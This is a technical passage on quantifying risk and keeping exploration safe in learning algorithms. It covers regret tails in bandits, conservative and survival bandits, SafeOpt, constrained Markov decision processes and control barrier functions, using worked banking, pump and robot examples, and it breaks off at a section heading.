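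None of these numbers alone determines whether a risk is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and not if another option offers the same benefits at lower risk. The bank might reasonably risk 220 for a probe with an expected net gain of 4,643, but not if it could get the same information from its existing records.

### How small risks add up

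Suppose two independent probes each have a 4 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 95 percent bound of zero. Together they have a 7.8 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined 95 percent bound is 100. A manager who added the two bounds would report no risk. CVaR does not have this defect. It is 80 for each probe and 103 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 160.

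The same problem is much larger for a system that runs thousands of probes. If each of 10,000 independent probes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

To keep the total chance below 1 percent, the operator can allow each probe a chance of one in a million. This works whether or not the probes are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

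Dependence between probes can change the chance of any harm without changing the expected number of harms. If all 10,000 probes share one software fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered, the chance of any harm is only 1 in 10,000, but if the fault is triggered, all the probes fail at once. The expected number of harms is one, the same as if each probe had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm.

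Showing at 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent trials with no harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about $3/p$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If one trial causes harm, the total required rises to about 4.7 million.

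After 10,000 harmless probes, the operator can claim only that the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000, three times the rate assumed above. This claim covers only future probes that resemble the past ones. The operator also has to fix the number of probes in advance, because checking the results repeatedly introduces further error.

### What an average regret can hide

Most of the regret guarantees described earlier are statements of expected loss and set no limit on rare bad runs.

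Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret matches the lower bound of Lai and Robbins exactly, including its constant. Thompson sampling is one example, and so is KL-UCB, a version of UCB that builds its confidence bounds from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For many kinds of continuous reward, including normally distributed ones, they proved that the regret $R(T)$ of any such algorithm over $T$ decisions satisfies

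$$\Pr(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for values of $x$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$. The symbol ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides agree in the long run, so the formula gives the rate of decline and not exact probabilities.

This decline is so slow that, if the tail were exactly $1/x$, regrets between 1,000 and 10,000 would add as much to the average as regrets between 100 and 1,000. Expected regret still grows only logarithmically, but the expected square of regret grows at least roughly as fast as $T$.

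The usual cause is a best arm that does badly in its first few trials. Suppose the best arm has mean $\mu_1$, the second-best has mean $\mu_2$, and the best arm's early results look like those of an arm with a mean $m$ below $\mu_2$. An optimised algorithm gives such an arm only about $\ln T / d(m,\mu_2)$ trials, where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The chance that the best arm produces $n$ results this misleading is about $e^{-n\, d(m,\mu_1)}$. Putting the two together gives

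$$\Pr(\text{best arm neglected}) \approx T^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}.$$

The ratio in the exponent is always above 1. For normal rewards it approaches 1 as $m$ falls, so the chance of neglecting the best arm for most of the run is roughly $1/T$. The opposite mistake, overrating an inferior arm, is far less likely to last. The algorithm keeps trying that arm, so its rewards would have to stay unusually high for a number of trials proportional to $T$ rather than $\ln T$.

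The tail is lighter when each reward is either a success or a failure, because an arm can do no worse than fail every time. The exponent becomes $\ln(1-\mu_1)/\ln(1-\mu_2)$. It is about 1.32 for arms B and A from the earlier examples, which have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The exponent falls towards 1 as the success rates of the two best arms get closer. Fan and Glynn's simulations of success-or-failure arms agreed with the formula over runs of 3,400 to 10,000 decisions.

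A wrong assumption about the rewards can make the tail heavier still. Suppose an algorithm is designed for normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. The tail then declines as $x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. If the true variance is larger than assumed, expected regret grows at least roughly as $T^{1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$ instead of logarithmically. This rate is $\sqrt{T}$ if the true variance is twice the assumed one, and $T^{0.9}$, which is nearly linear, if it is ten times as large. If the true variance is only 10 percent larger, the rate is about $T^{0.09}$. Any underestimate of the variance breaks the logarithmic guarantee, but a small one would do much damage only over a very long run.

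Rewards that depend on earlier rewards cause similar trouble, even when the algorithm has the right variance. If an arm's rewards are normally distributed and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, expected regret grows at least roughly as $T^{2/3}$. A lender can face this problem when a local slump produces a run of defaults in a band that is sound over the longer term.

The remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn modified KL-UCB so that it explores $1+b$ times as much, and proved that the tail then declines at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. Expected regret rises by the same factor. For arms A and B, doubling the exploration would raise the expected loss over 10,000 decisions from about 45 successes to about 90, and the exponent from 1.32 to 2.64. The extra exploration also protects against underestimating the variance. The algorithm designed for normal rewards keeps logarithmic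 regret as long as the true variance is no more than $1+b$ times the variance it assumes. Fan and Glynn also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a tail this light across a class of problems while exploring less.

The result makes UCB1's exploration seem less excessive. For rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1's bonus corresponds to four times the exploration that the normal-reward version needs, so its tail falls at least as fast as $x^{-4}$. Practitioners who shrink the bonus to improve average results lose some of this protection.

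Fan and Glynn's exact results for KL-UCB cover rewards from a family of distributions with one unknown parameter. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis to much broader classes, including all rewards within fixed bounds and some with heavy tails. They adapted an optimal UCB algorithm to these classes and derived an upper bound on the chance of large regret, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound when rewards take finitely many values. They also showed that neither the bounded nor the heavy-tailed class has the property that forces the tail to $1/x$ in every problem. The tail may therefore be somewhat lighter than $1/x$ for the bank, whose loans have only two possible results, but it still declines only as a power of $x$.

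### Bandits that avoid risky arms

A drug with the best average effect may harm some patients badly. *Risk-aware bandits* therefore rank arms by something other than the mean. Tan and colleagues describe algorithms for several such measures, including CVaR and the *mean-variance* score $\gamma\mu - \sigma^2$. With $\gamma = 0$ this score favours the arm with the lowest variance, and as $\gamma$ grows its ranking approaches the ranking by mean reward. Regret then measures how far the chosen arms fall short of the best arm on the chosen risk measure.

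This addresses a different danger from the one Fan and Glynn describe. It favours arms with less harmful outcomes, but after a bad start the algorithm can still choose the best of them too rarely, and the usual guarantee is still about expected regret.

It also does not make exploration itself safe. One algorithm in the survey, Risk-LCB, adapts UCB by choosing the arm with the smallest lower confidence limit on risk. Like UCB, it favours arms with few trials, whose risk is still uncertain. A system that must avoid dangerous arms while learning should use the upper limit instead, as algorithms that enforce safety limits do.

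Risk measures are also harder to learn than means. Tan and colleagues show that CVaR can magnify an error in the estimated distribution of outcomes by a factor of up to $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 20 at the 95 percent level. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) compared Risk-LCB with a form of Thompson sampling on CVaR over 200 simulated runs. Risk-LCB explored more than necessary, and its regret grew as the square of the logarithm of the number of decisions. An operator who fears rare disasters should check the spread of results before choosing the algorithm with the lower average regret, given what Fan and Glynn found about ordinary regret.

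### False, or only unlucky?

Suppose the bank promised a loss of at most 220 with probability 0.95, and then lost 250 because 50 borrowers defaulted. If the true default rate is 40 percent, about 2.7 percent of probes will have 50 or more defaults, so the bank may just have been unlucky. A loss of 700 takes 80 defaults, which is practically impossible at that rate if borrowers default independently, so one of the assumptions must have been false.

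A false statement of risk can also pass its test. If the true default rate is 50 percent, the average loss is 250, but the bank still has a 38 percent chance of losing no more than 220. Its managers would then probably conclude that their forecast was sound.

A single probe is therefore weak evidence about whether a single statement of risk was accurate, and it is better to check many statements together. Statements are *calibrated* if the events they give a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time. If a company has made 200 independent statements with 95 percent bounds on losses, it should expect about 10 losses above their bounds. If there are 20, the bounds are almost certainly too low.

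Checking stated risks against the number of observed harms has almost no statistical power when the harms are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 probes, each with a claimed 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and nothing goes wrong. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing no harm is 90 percent. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 37 percent. A single harm would be a reason to investigate, but there is nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one harm even if every claim is correct.

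The company can instead check whether its forecasts of milder, more common events, such as missed payments or near misses, are calibrated. This helps only if the same model also forecasts the rarer, more severe events, and even then it can be accurate about missed payments but badly wrong about a collapse in the local economy.

The company can also test separately the failures that must combine to cause harm. If an accident happens only when a limit check and an alarm both fail, 3,000 successful tests of each show with 95 percent confidence that each fails less than once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million times, and the company avoids the 3 million trials needed to show this directly. But a power cut could disable both at once, and separate tests would not reveal that.

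Kaplan and Garrick also describe pooling evidence from similar installations. The experience of other plants provides a prior for a new plant, and the new plant's own record then updates it. A bank could use other lenders' experience in the same way, though someone would still have to decide which lenders are similar enough.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Critics of a major American study of reactor safety objected that a list of scenarios is never complete, and that nobody can give a probability to something nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied first that this objection applies to every alternative. Declining to build a reactor also has unforeseen consequences, so the objection alone is not enough to choose between building and not building.

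That is true, but the alternatives are seldom equally unfamiliar. A bank that has refused a band of applicants for twenty years has had time to notice the unexpected effects of refusing them. It has no such experience with a new kind of loan, so it has good reason to allow for more surprises there.

Their second reply was to add a category called "other", which contains every scenario not on the list, and to estimate its probability like that of any other category. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* confirms that analysts often do this. They always have one piece of evidence to start from, which is that no such scenario has happened yet, since they would otherwise have listed it. They then use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability from that evidence.

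The answer still depends heavily on the prior. After 10,000 harmless trials, someone who began by treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely should put the chance of harm in the next trial at about 1 in 10,000. Someone whose prior counted as much as a million trials, with an expected rate of one in a million, should still put it at about one in a million. Kaplan and Garrick maintain that rational people with identical information must reach the same assessment. If so, these two people must know different things, but for harms that nobody has imagined it is hard to see what the difference would be.

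The category also has no obvious entry in the third column of the list. A record free of harm is evidence about how often unlisted harms occur, but not about how large they might be, and the bank cannot calculate an expected loss or a CVaR without a size.

A hard cap is more useful here because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to foresee the cause. It has to be based on what is possible rather than what seems likely. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst case, the most severe outcome physically possible, from the worst credible case, the most severe outcome analysts consider plausible. A cap based on the worst credible case depends on the same judgement the critic distrusts.

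The bank's cap of 1,000 covers anything that might stop its borrowers repaying, including causes its managers never considered. It does not cover a fine for discriminatory lending or a leak of the applicants' data. The bank needs to set separate limits for those harms or say in the statement that it has none, and some harms have no upper limit.

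## Keeping exploration within a stated limit

A bank that makes one probe of 100 loans can limit its loss by making no more of them. A system that explores for years needs a rule for checking, before each trial, whether its limit still allows another. Some limits apply to the total loss, which suits an online shop because it can earn back the money it loses in a bad afternoon. Others apply to each trial, which suits a boiler controller because later successes can't undo the damage if the boiler bursts.

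### A ledger for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe the manager of an imaginary company who wants to use a bandit algorithm on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of current revenue at any time. Ordinary UCB tries every arm early on, however bad, so it could easily break this limit. Wu and colleagues state the limit as

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

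where $\mu_0$ is the mean reward of the baseline policy and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that the company is willing to lose. The condition must hold after every decision, so good results next month cannot make up for a breach today. The *budget* is the left side minus the right side, and the system may explore as long as the budget stays at or above zero.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) uses the simplest form of this ledger. The system adds up the rewards it has received and assumes that the next trial will yield none. If the budget would still be at or above zero, the system runs the trial. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

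Suppose the baseline action always gives a reward of 0.5, other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The limit then requires an average reward of at least 0.45 per decision. Each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget, and a trial that gives no reward subtracts 0.45, so the system needs nine baseline plays before its first trial.

| Decision | Action | Reward | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
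| 1–9 | baseline | 0.5 each | 0.45 |
| 10 | trial | 1 | 1.00 |
| 11 | trial | 0 | 0.55 |
| 12 | trial | 0 | 0.10 |
| 13–19 | baseline | 0.5 each | 0.45 |
| 20 | trial | 0 | 0.00 |

The success at decision 10 added enough reward to cover the next two trials. An arm with a mean reward of 0.6 adds 0.15 per trial on average, three times as much as the baseline, so exploring a good arm soon recovers the reward set aside for it. An arm with a mean of 0.4 loses only 0.05 per trial on average, but the system must still set aside 0.45 each time. A stricter limit requires many more baseline plays before the first trial, with 99 needed at $\alpha$ = 0.01.

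This version is certain to keep the limit, both on the money actually received and on the average. Du and colleagues have in mind a start-up in debt, which cannot accept even a small chance of missing its minimum earnings. This certainty requires the baseline's reward to be a known constant, like interest on a deposit, or at least to lie in a known range above zero. An old web page design that gets either a click or nothing from each visitor doesn't qualify as a baseline, because it can have a run of visitors who don't click.

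### Using what the system has learned

Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, gives credit for what earlier trials have shown. At each decision it finds the arm that UCB would take, $J_t$, and calculates a pessimistic value for the budget after taking it:

$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \lambda_{a_s}(t) + \lambda_{J_t}(t) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

Here $\lambda_a(t)$ is the current lower confidence bound on the mean reward of arm $a$, and the baseline's bound is $\mu_0$. If $\xi_t$ is at least zero, the system takes the UCB arm; otherwise it takes the baseline. The sum applies the current bounds to all past trials, so new evidence that an arm is good also raises the reward credited to earlier trials of it.

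With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the confidence bounds hold at all times, so the system never breaks the limit. The guarantee covers mean rewards, so an unlucky run can still leave the company with less cash than the formula gives. Wu and colleagues also show that the system can learn $\mu_0$ as it goes, with regret of the same order.

### Saving up first costs more

A simpler approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the baseline until the budget covers the most regret that UCB's guarantee allows, and then runs UCB without restriction. Suppose the guarantee caps regret at 500 over 10,000 decisions, and each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget. The budget would take 10,000 plays to reach 500, so the system would play only the baseline for the whole period.

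Over a million decisions, a guarantee that grows with the square root of time would cap regret at 5,000, and saving that much takes 100,000 plays of the baseline. If the best arm yields 0.1 more per play than the baseline, the company gives up 10,000 over those plays, twice the cap on regret. The reward lost by waiting is always UCB's worst-case regret multiplied by $\Delta_0/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best arm, so it grows as fast as that regret.

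Conservative UCB saves only for trials that might actually fall short. UCB makes few trials of an arm once the arm looks clearly worse, and trials of good arms refill the budget, so the number of baseline plays grows only logarithmically. With $K$ alternatives and $T$ decisions, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows roughly as $\log T$. The first term is the usual regret of UCB and the second is the price of the limit. When $T$ grows a hundredfold, the first term grows about tenfold and the second hardly changes. Du and colleagues remove even the logarithm, so that their added price does not depend on $T$ at all.

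No algorithm can avoid the extra regret from the limit in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{KT}$, whichever is larger, even if the limit applies only to the total at the end. The extra regret is smaller when the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm and the other arms are clearly worse, because baseline plays lose little and the system soon drops the bad arms. If an opponent chooses the rewards, the added term in their proof grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 in the example instead of 20. They leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce this term.

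### Too much caution in practice

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues found in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) that Conservative UCB often keeps to the baseline for much longer than the limit requires. In a simulation, a version that was given the true means, and could therefore calculate the budget exactly, had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. The real algorithm had much more. The limit itself added very little regret, and most of the increase came from the algorithm's pessimistic estimate of how much budget it had left.

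This effect can be large. Under the tighter of the two confidence formulas in the paper by Wu and colleagues, with four alternatives and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials has a lower bound of only about 0.18. The arm has earned 15 more than the limit requires, but the ledger records a shortfall of 27, which takes about 530 baseline plays to cover. The lower bound does not pass 0.45 until about the 790th trial. The formula allows for noisier rewards than the yes-or-no rewards in this example. Intervals half as wide would be enough here, but the ledger would still record a shortfall of 6 after 100 trials.

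Garcelon and colleagues add up the rewards from all non-baseline actions and subtract one safety margin from the total, instead of a separate margin for each arm. Chance errors on different arms partly cancel in the total, so this margin is often smaller, though they cannot prove that it always is. When the UCB arm fails the check, their algorithm takes the most promising arm that passes, and uses the baseline only if no passing arm looks better. It did better than earlier algorithms in simulations and on real data, but its proven regret bound is of the same order as theirs.

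They also question whether the limit must hold after every decision. If a manager checks the results only every few days, the system can explore early and recover before the next check. The longer the interval, the closer the regret comes to that of an algorithm with no limit, but the company must be able to survive whatever happens between checks.

### When the system sees only preferences

A search engine or chatbot often learns which of two answers a user preferred, but gets no score for either. Such a system, called a *dueling bandit*, cannot keep the usual running total of reward, because comparisons measure only the difference between two options, not how good either one is. If it falls back on the baseline by showing the baseline answer twice, the user's choice is random and the system learns nothing from it.

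Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, score each item by its probability of beating the best item. They require the total score of the better item in each pair to stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's total. Any pair that contains the baseline meets this requirement, so when the budget runs low, the system shows the baseline next to whichever promising item it can learn most from. The system keeps learning while it rebuilds the budget, though users may still see one poor option in a pair.

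They tested two such algorithms against versions without a limit, with 50 runs of 10,000 rounds for each setting. The *safety ratio* is the system's total score divided by the baseline's.

| | Linear model of preferences | General model of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio allowed | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest mean ratio without a limit | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the allowed ratio | about the first 100 | about the first 190 |
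| Lowest mean ratio with the limit | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret compared with no limit | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

Always showing the baseline item was also safe, but its regret was 3.5 times that of the limited algorithm in the linear case and 2.47 times in the general case. The limit added the most regret when it was strict.

These ratios are averages over the 50 runs, so a single run could still have breached the limit. Deb and colleagues also tuned the width of the confidence bounds on separate runs, and in the linear case the limited algorithm used bounds only 5 percent as wide as the theory requires. They acknowledge that their proof does not cover the tuned algorithms and that the safety they observed is an experimental result.

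### Can the total loss stay fixed?

A limit of 10 percent allows the total loss to grow every day. In the ledger example, the system may fall 500 behind the baseline after 10,000 decisions and 50,000 behind after a million. A company might prefer to promise that the system will never fall more than, say, 5 behind.

A system can keep exploration within a stated limit if it sees the result of every action, including those it did not take. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, give the example of a fund manager who can look up the day's return on every share. Their algorithm's expected loss relative to a chosen baseline grows at most as the square of the logarithm of time, and the algorithm still learns to compete with the best fixed choice. On daily share prices from 2015 to 2024, it stayed close to a market index fund while keeping up with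 Nvidia, the best single share in hindsight.

Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that the promise is impossible for bandit systems, which lack this information, when the baseline is a single action. If a system keeps its loss relative to that action constant, its regret relative to at least one other action cannot grow more slowly than time.

The reason resembles the one Lai and Robbins gave for never giving up on an inferior arm. If a new arm is 0.1 worse than the baseline and the company accepts a total expected loss of 5, the system can try the arm only 50 times on average, however long it runs. This leaves a fixed risk of abandoning a better arm for good. A percentage limit avoids this because the loss it allows keeps growing, which makes room for more trials.

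Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, avoid the impossibility when the baseline policy is random and takes every action with probability at least $p$. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a cautious baseline plays each move a third of the time. If the loss from each decision is between 0 and 1, their algorithm's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by at most 1. Its regret relative to the best fixed strategy is at most of order $\sqrt{T}/p$, apart from logarithmic factors.

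The algorithm mostly follows the baseline and gives a small weight to a learning rule. It estimates the losses of the other actions by inverse propensity weighting. When the baseline looks clearly inferior, the algorithm doubles the learning rule's weight and starts a new phase. To leave the first three phases, it must have estimated gains over the baseline of at least 1, 2 and 4 respectively. The fourth phase can lose at most 8 relative to the baseline, so the total loss is at most 1. The same arithmetic holds for later phases.

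A website that already shows 2 percent of visitors a random choice of two designs has a baseline of this kind, with $p$ = 0.01. The guarantee doesn't remove the losses from those random trials, because the website has already accepted them as part of its baseline. The guarantee is also weak over short periods. With $p$ = 0.01 and 10,000 decisions, $\sqrt{T}/p$ is 10,000, which is the most the website could lose anyway. A bank that refuses everyone below 600 has $p$ = 0 for those loans, so the method doesn't work for them.

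### When losses end the game

The ledger requires a baseline that reliably earns something. An investor with a small fund may have no such option, and has to stop when the money runs out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies this case. The system starts with a reserve $B$, adds every reward to it, including negative ones, and stops permanently if the reserve reaches zero.

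The arm with the best average may then be the wrong one to start with. Suppose arm X gains 1 with probability 0.10, loses 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise changes nothing, while arm Y gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4. Y earns 0.2 per play on average and X only 0.09. For arms like these, the chance of eventual ruin is the ratio of the loss probability to the gain probability, raised to the power $B$. With a reserve of $B = 5$, the chance of ruin is about 13 percent for Y and 1 in 100,000 for X.

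An investor who knew these numbers would play X first. About 500 plays of X raise the reserve to 50, which lowers the chance of ruin under Y to about 2 in a billion. Those plays earn about 55 less than Y would have, but that is much better than a 13 percent chance of losing most of the 2,000 that Y would earn over 10,000 plays.

A real system has to learn the odds while its reserve is still small, and any policy can lose its first few plays. Riou and colleagues prove that for every policy, there is some set of arms on which another policy earns more, by an amount that grows in proportion to $T$. They therefore look for a policy that no other policy can improve on for some sets of arms without doing worse for others. Their policy, for rewards of −1, 0 and 1, favours survival early on and switches to pursuing average reward once the reserve is large.

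### A limit on every trial

A machine operator may have to avoid trying even one bad setting. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for a machine's best setting while trying only settings it can certify as safe. A setting $x$ is safe if its unknown performance $f(x)$ is at least some threshold $h$.

The algorithm needs at least one setting that the operator already knows to be safe. It also needs a smoothness assumption, in this case that performance changes by at most $L$ when the setting changes by one unit. If $\ell_t(x)$ is the lower confidence bound at $x$ after $t$ trials, the safe set grows as follows:

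$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{ x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h \right\}.$$

A setting enters the safe set if it is so close to a good one that performance could not fall below $h$ between the two. Within the safe set, the algorithm considers only settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the set. It tries the one whose performance is most uncertain.

Suppose a pump has settings from 0 to 14. Its performance changes by at most 1 per unit of setting, and a performance below 0 would damage it. Its sensor is accurate to within 0.2, so subtracting 0.2 from a reading gives a lower bound on performance. The operator knows that setting 3 is safe. The table shows only the upper edge of the safe set.

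| Setting tried | Reading | Lower bound | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 7.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

The safe set grows in large steps where performance is high and stops growing near unsafe settings. Some settings just above 7.5 may be harmless, but the sensor's error is too large to confirm this.

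Now suppose the pump would also run safely at settings between 9 and 14, with its best performance of 3 at setting 12. SafeOpt will never try setting 12, because the settings it would need to cross are unsafe. It is guaranteed to come close to the best setting it can reach from its starting point. More trials would not help, because the results so far are equally consistent with a pump that breaks at 12. An operator who learned from the manufacturer that setting 12 is safe could add it as a second starting point.

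If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the certificate is wrong too. Suppose performance is 2 at setting 5 and then falls by 3 per unit. After the second trial, the algorithm still certifies everything up to 6.1, where performance would be −1.3, and its next trial damages the pump. The two earlier readings would not have warned the operator, since both came from settings below 5. Much like a lender who extrapolates below its cut-off, the operator relies on a claim about settings nobody has tried. The operator therefore has to get the value of $L$ from physics, the manufacturer or earlier machines.

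In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a real quadrotor drone, starting from a poor but safe controller. SafeOpt normally checks a grid of settings, which becomes impossible with many parameters, since 40 parameters with ten values each give $10^{40}$ combinations. In 2019, Johannes Kirschner and colleagues instead searched along one line at a time, and tuned up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser to increase its beam intensity while keeping within its operating limits.

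### Does the stated probability hold?

Most versions of SafeOpt use a Gaussian process to predict performance. The confidence interval at setting $x$ is then

$$m_t(x) \pm \beta_t\, s_t(x),$$

where $m_t(x)$ is the predicted performance and $s_t(x)$ its standard deviation. For the interval to hold at every setting and every time with probability $1-\delta$, the multiplier $\beta_t$ has to reflect the sensor noise, the data so far, $\delta$, and an upper limit on how complicated the true function is. Mathematicians measure that last quantity by a norm, and an engineer usually has no way to find its value for a real machine.

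Christian Fiedler and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that common implementations avoid the problem by replacing the required multiplier with a guess, which voids the safety guarantee. If the multiplier is fixed at 2, for example, the true value lies below the two-standard-deviation interval about 2.3 percent of the time, even when the Gaussian process describes the machine perfectly. At the edge of the safe set, where the lower bound equals the threshold, each such miss is an unsafe trial. If the misses were independent, 100 trials at the edge would include at least one with a probability of about 90 percent. Errors at neighbouring settings are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but the multiplier of 2 is still not derived from the $\delta$ that the operator stated. The same objection applies to the narrowed bounds in the dueling-bandit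 experiments.

Fiedler and colleagues propose several repairs. One version of SafeOpt calculates the multiplier from recent mathematical bounds, which keeps the guarantee if the operator can supply the limit on complexity. Another version doesn't need that limit. It certifies settings using only known limits on the slope and the sensor error, as in the pump example, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among the certified settings. In their tests, this version was safe and performed better than the established method on several kinds of function. They also adapted it to problems with more parameters.

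The second repair seems more useful for practitioners, because an engineer can often estimate how fast pressure rises when a valve opens, and a colleague can dispute the estimate. But the stated risk still depends on that estimate, and doubling the estimate to be careful halves the size of each step.

### Why a limit on average cost permits disasters

SafeOpt treats each trial as a fresh start, but a robot's action also changes the situation in which it acts next. Researchers usually model such problems as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each action in each state brings a reward $r$ and a separate cost $c$. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that solves

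$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit on expected cost.

This limit has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence. A delivery robot limited to an average of 1 unit of damage per trip could do 1 unit on every trip by scratching a door, or 1,000 units once in 1,000 trips by knocking someone down a flight of stairs. The designer can instead set the cost to 1 if someone falls and 0 otherwise, so that $d$ limits the probability of a fall. At $d$ = 0.001 per trip, the limit would still allow an average of up to 10 falls in 10,000 trips.

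The constraint also usually applies to the finished policy, not to the learning period. A common training method subtracts a penalty $\lambda c$ from the reward, raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above $d$, and lowers it when the average cost is below $d$. The robot has to collide with things to learn which actions cause collisions. In a simulator these collisions only use computing time, but with a real robot they do damage before the penalty has any effect.

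### Staying safe while learning

Some recent methods aim to keep to the limit throughout learning. ActSafe, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2025, learns a model of how the system responds to actions and how uncertain the model's predictions are. It explores where the model is most uncertain, but only under policies that stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. The researchers prove that ActSafe stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof assumes that the system's dynamics and the quantity being limited are regular enough for the model's uncertainty estimates to be correct, and that the operator can supply a safe starting policy.

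*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy, which an operator might obtain from a simulator or old records. The learning system explores as long as, on a pessimistic estimate, it could still hand over to the cautious policy and finish within the limit. Suppose the limit for a trip is 10 units and the robot has used 3. If the estimate is that the next action followed by the cautious policy would use at most 6 more, the robot may try the action. If the estimate is 8, it hands over to the cautious policy at once. The paper proves safety during learning under assumptions about the model, and reports successful tests on simulated benchmarks and real hardware.

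The idea resembles the bandit ledger, but the fallback is harder to guarantee. A website can show its old design to the next visitor whatever it showed the last one, but a robot already running towards the stairs may be unable to stop, even under the most cautious policy. The check therefore has to establish that the fallback will still work from the state the robot is about to enter. Both methods also limit only the expected loss, which can allow a rare disaster unless the designer defines the loss to account for one.

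A *control barrier function* restricts each step instead of an average. The designer defines a quantity $b(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and a filter changes any action that would reduce it too quickly. One common condition is

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\, b(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

If $b$ is a slow robot's distance from a staircase and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the robot may move at most 2 metres closer when it is 10 metres away, and at most 0.4 metres closer when it is 2 metres away. A learning algorithm can propose any action, and the robot never reaches the edge as long as it moves as the filter predicts.

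The prediction has to cover everything that could push the robot further. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot slides an extra 0.5 metres at every step. If it starts 2 metres from the edge, it moves to 1.1 metres, then to 0.38, and then over, although the filter approved every action. A designer who knew that slides could reach 0.5 metres could subtract that from the permitted movement and stop the robot in time. As with the slope in SafeOpt, the designer has to know this number before the robot explores, because the robot could learn it only by sliding.

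## When a mistake cannot be undone

A delivery robot that wrecks itself on a staircase in its first week can't make up for the loss with later deliveries. Most regret guarantees don't cover this case, because they are proved under the assumption that a system can recover from early losses.

In a bandit problem, the assumption is usually a limit on rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, fifty trials of terrible arms reduce the total reward by at most 50, which hardly matters over a million decisions. Conservative bandits also rely on a limit on the loss from one trial. When actions change the state of the system, theorists usually assume either that someone resets it from time to time or that it can get from any state to any other.

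*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out a less obvious version of the assumption. Some definitions of regret compare the system only with the best it could do from its current state. Under such a definition, a wrecked robot incurs no further regret, because no action could improve its outcome.

### Heaven or Hell

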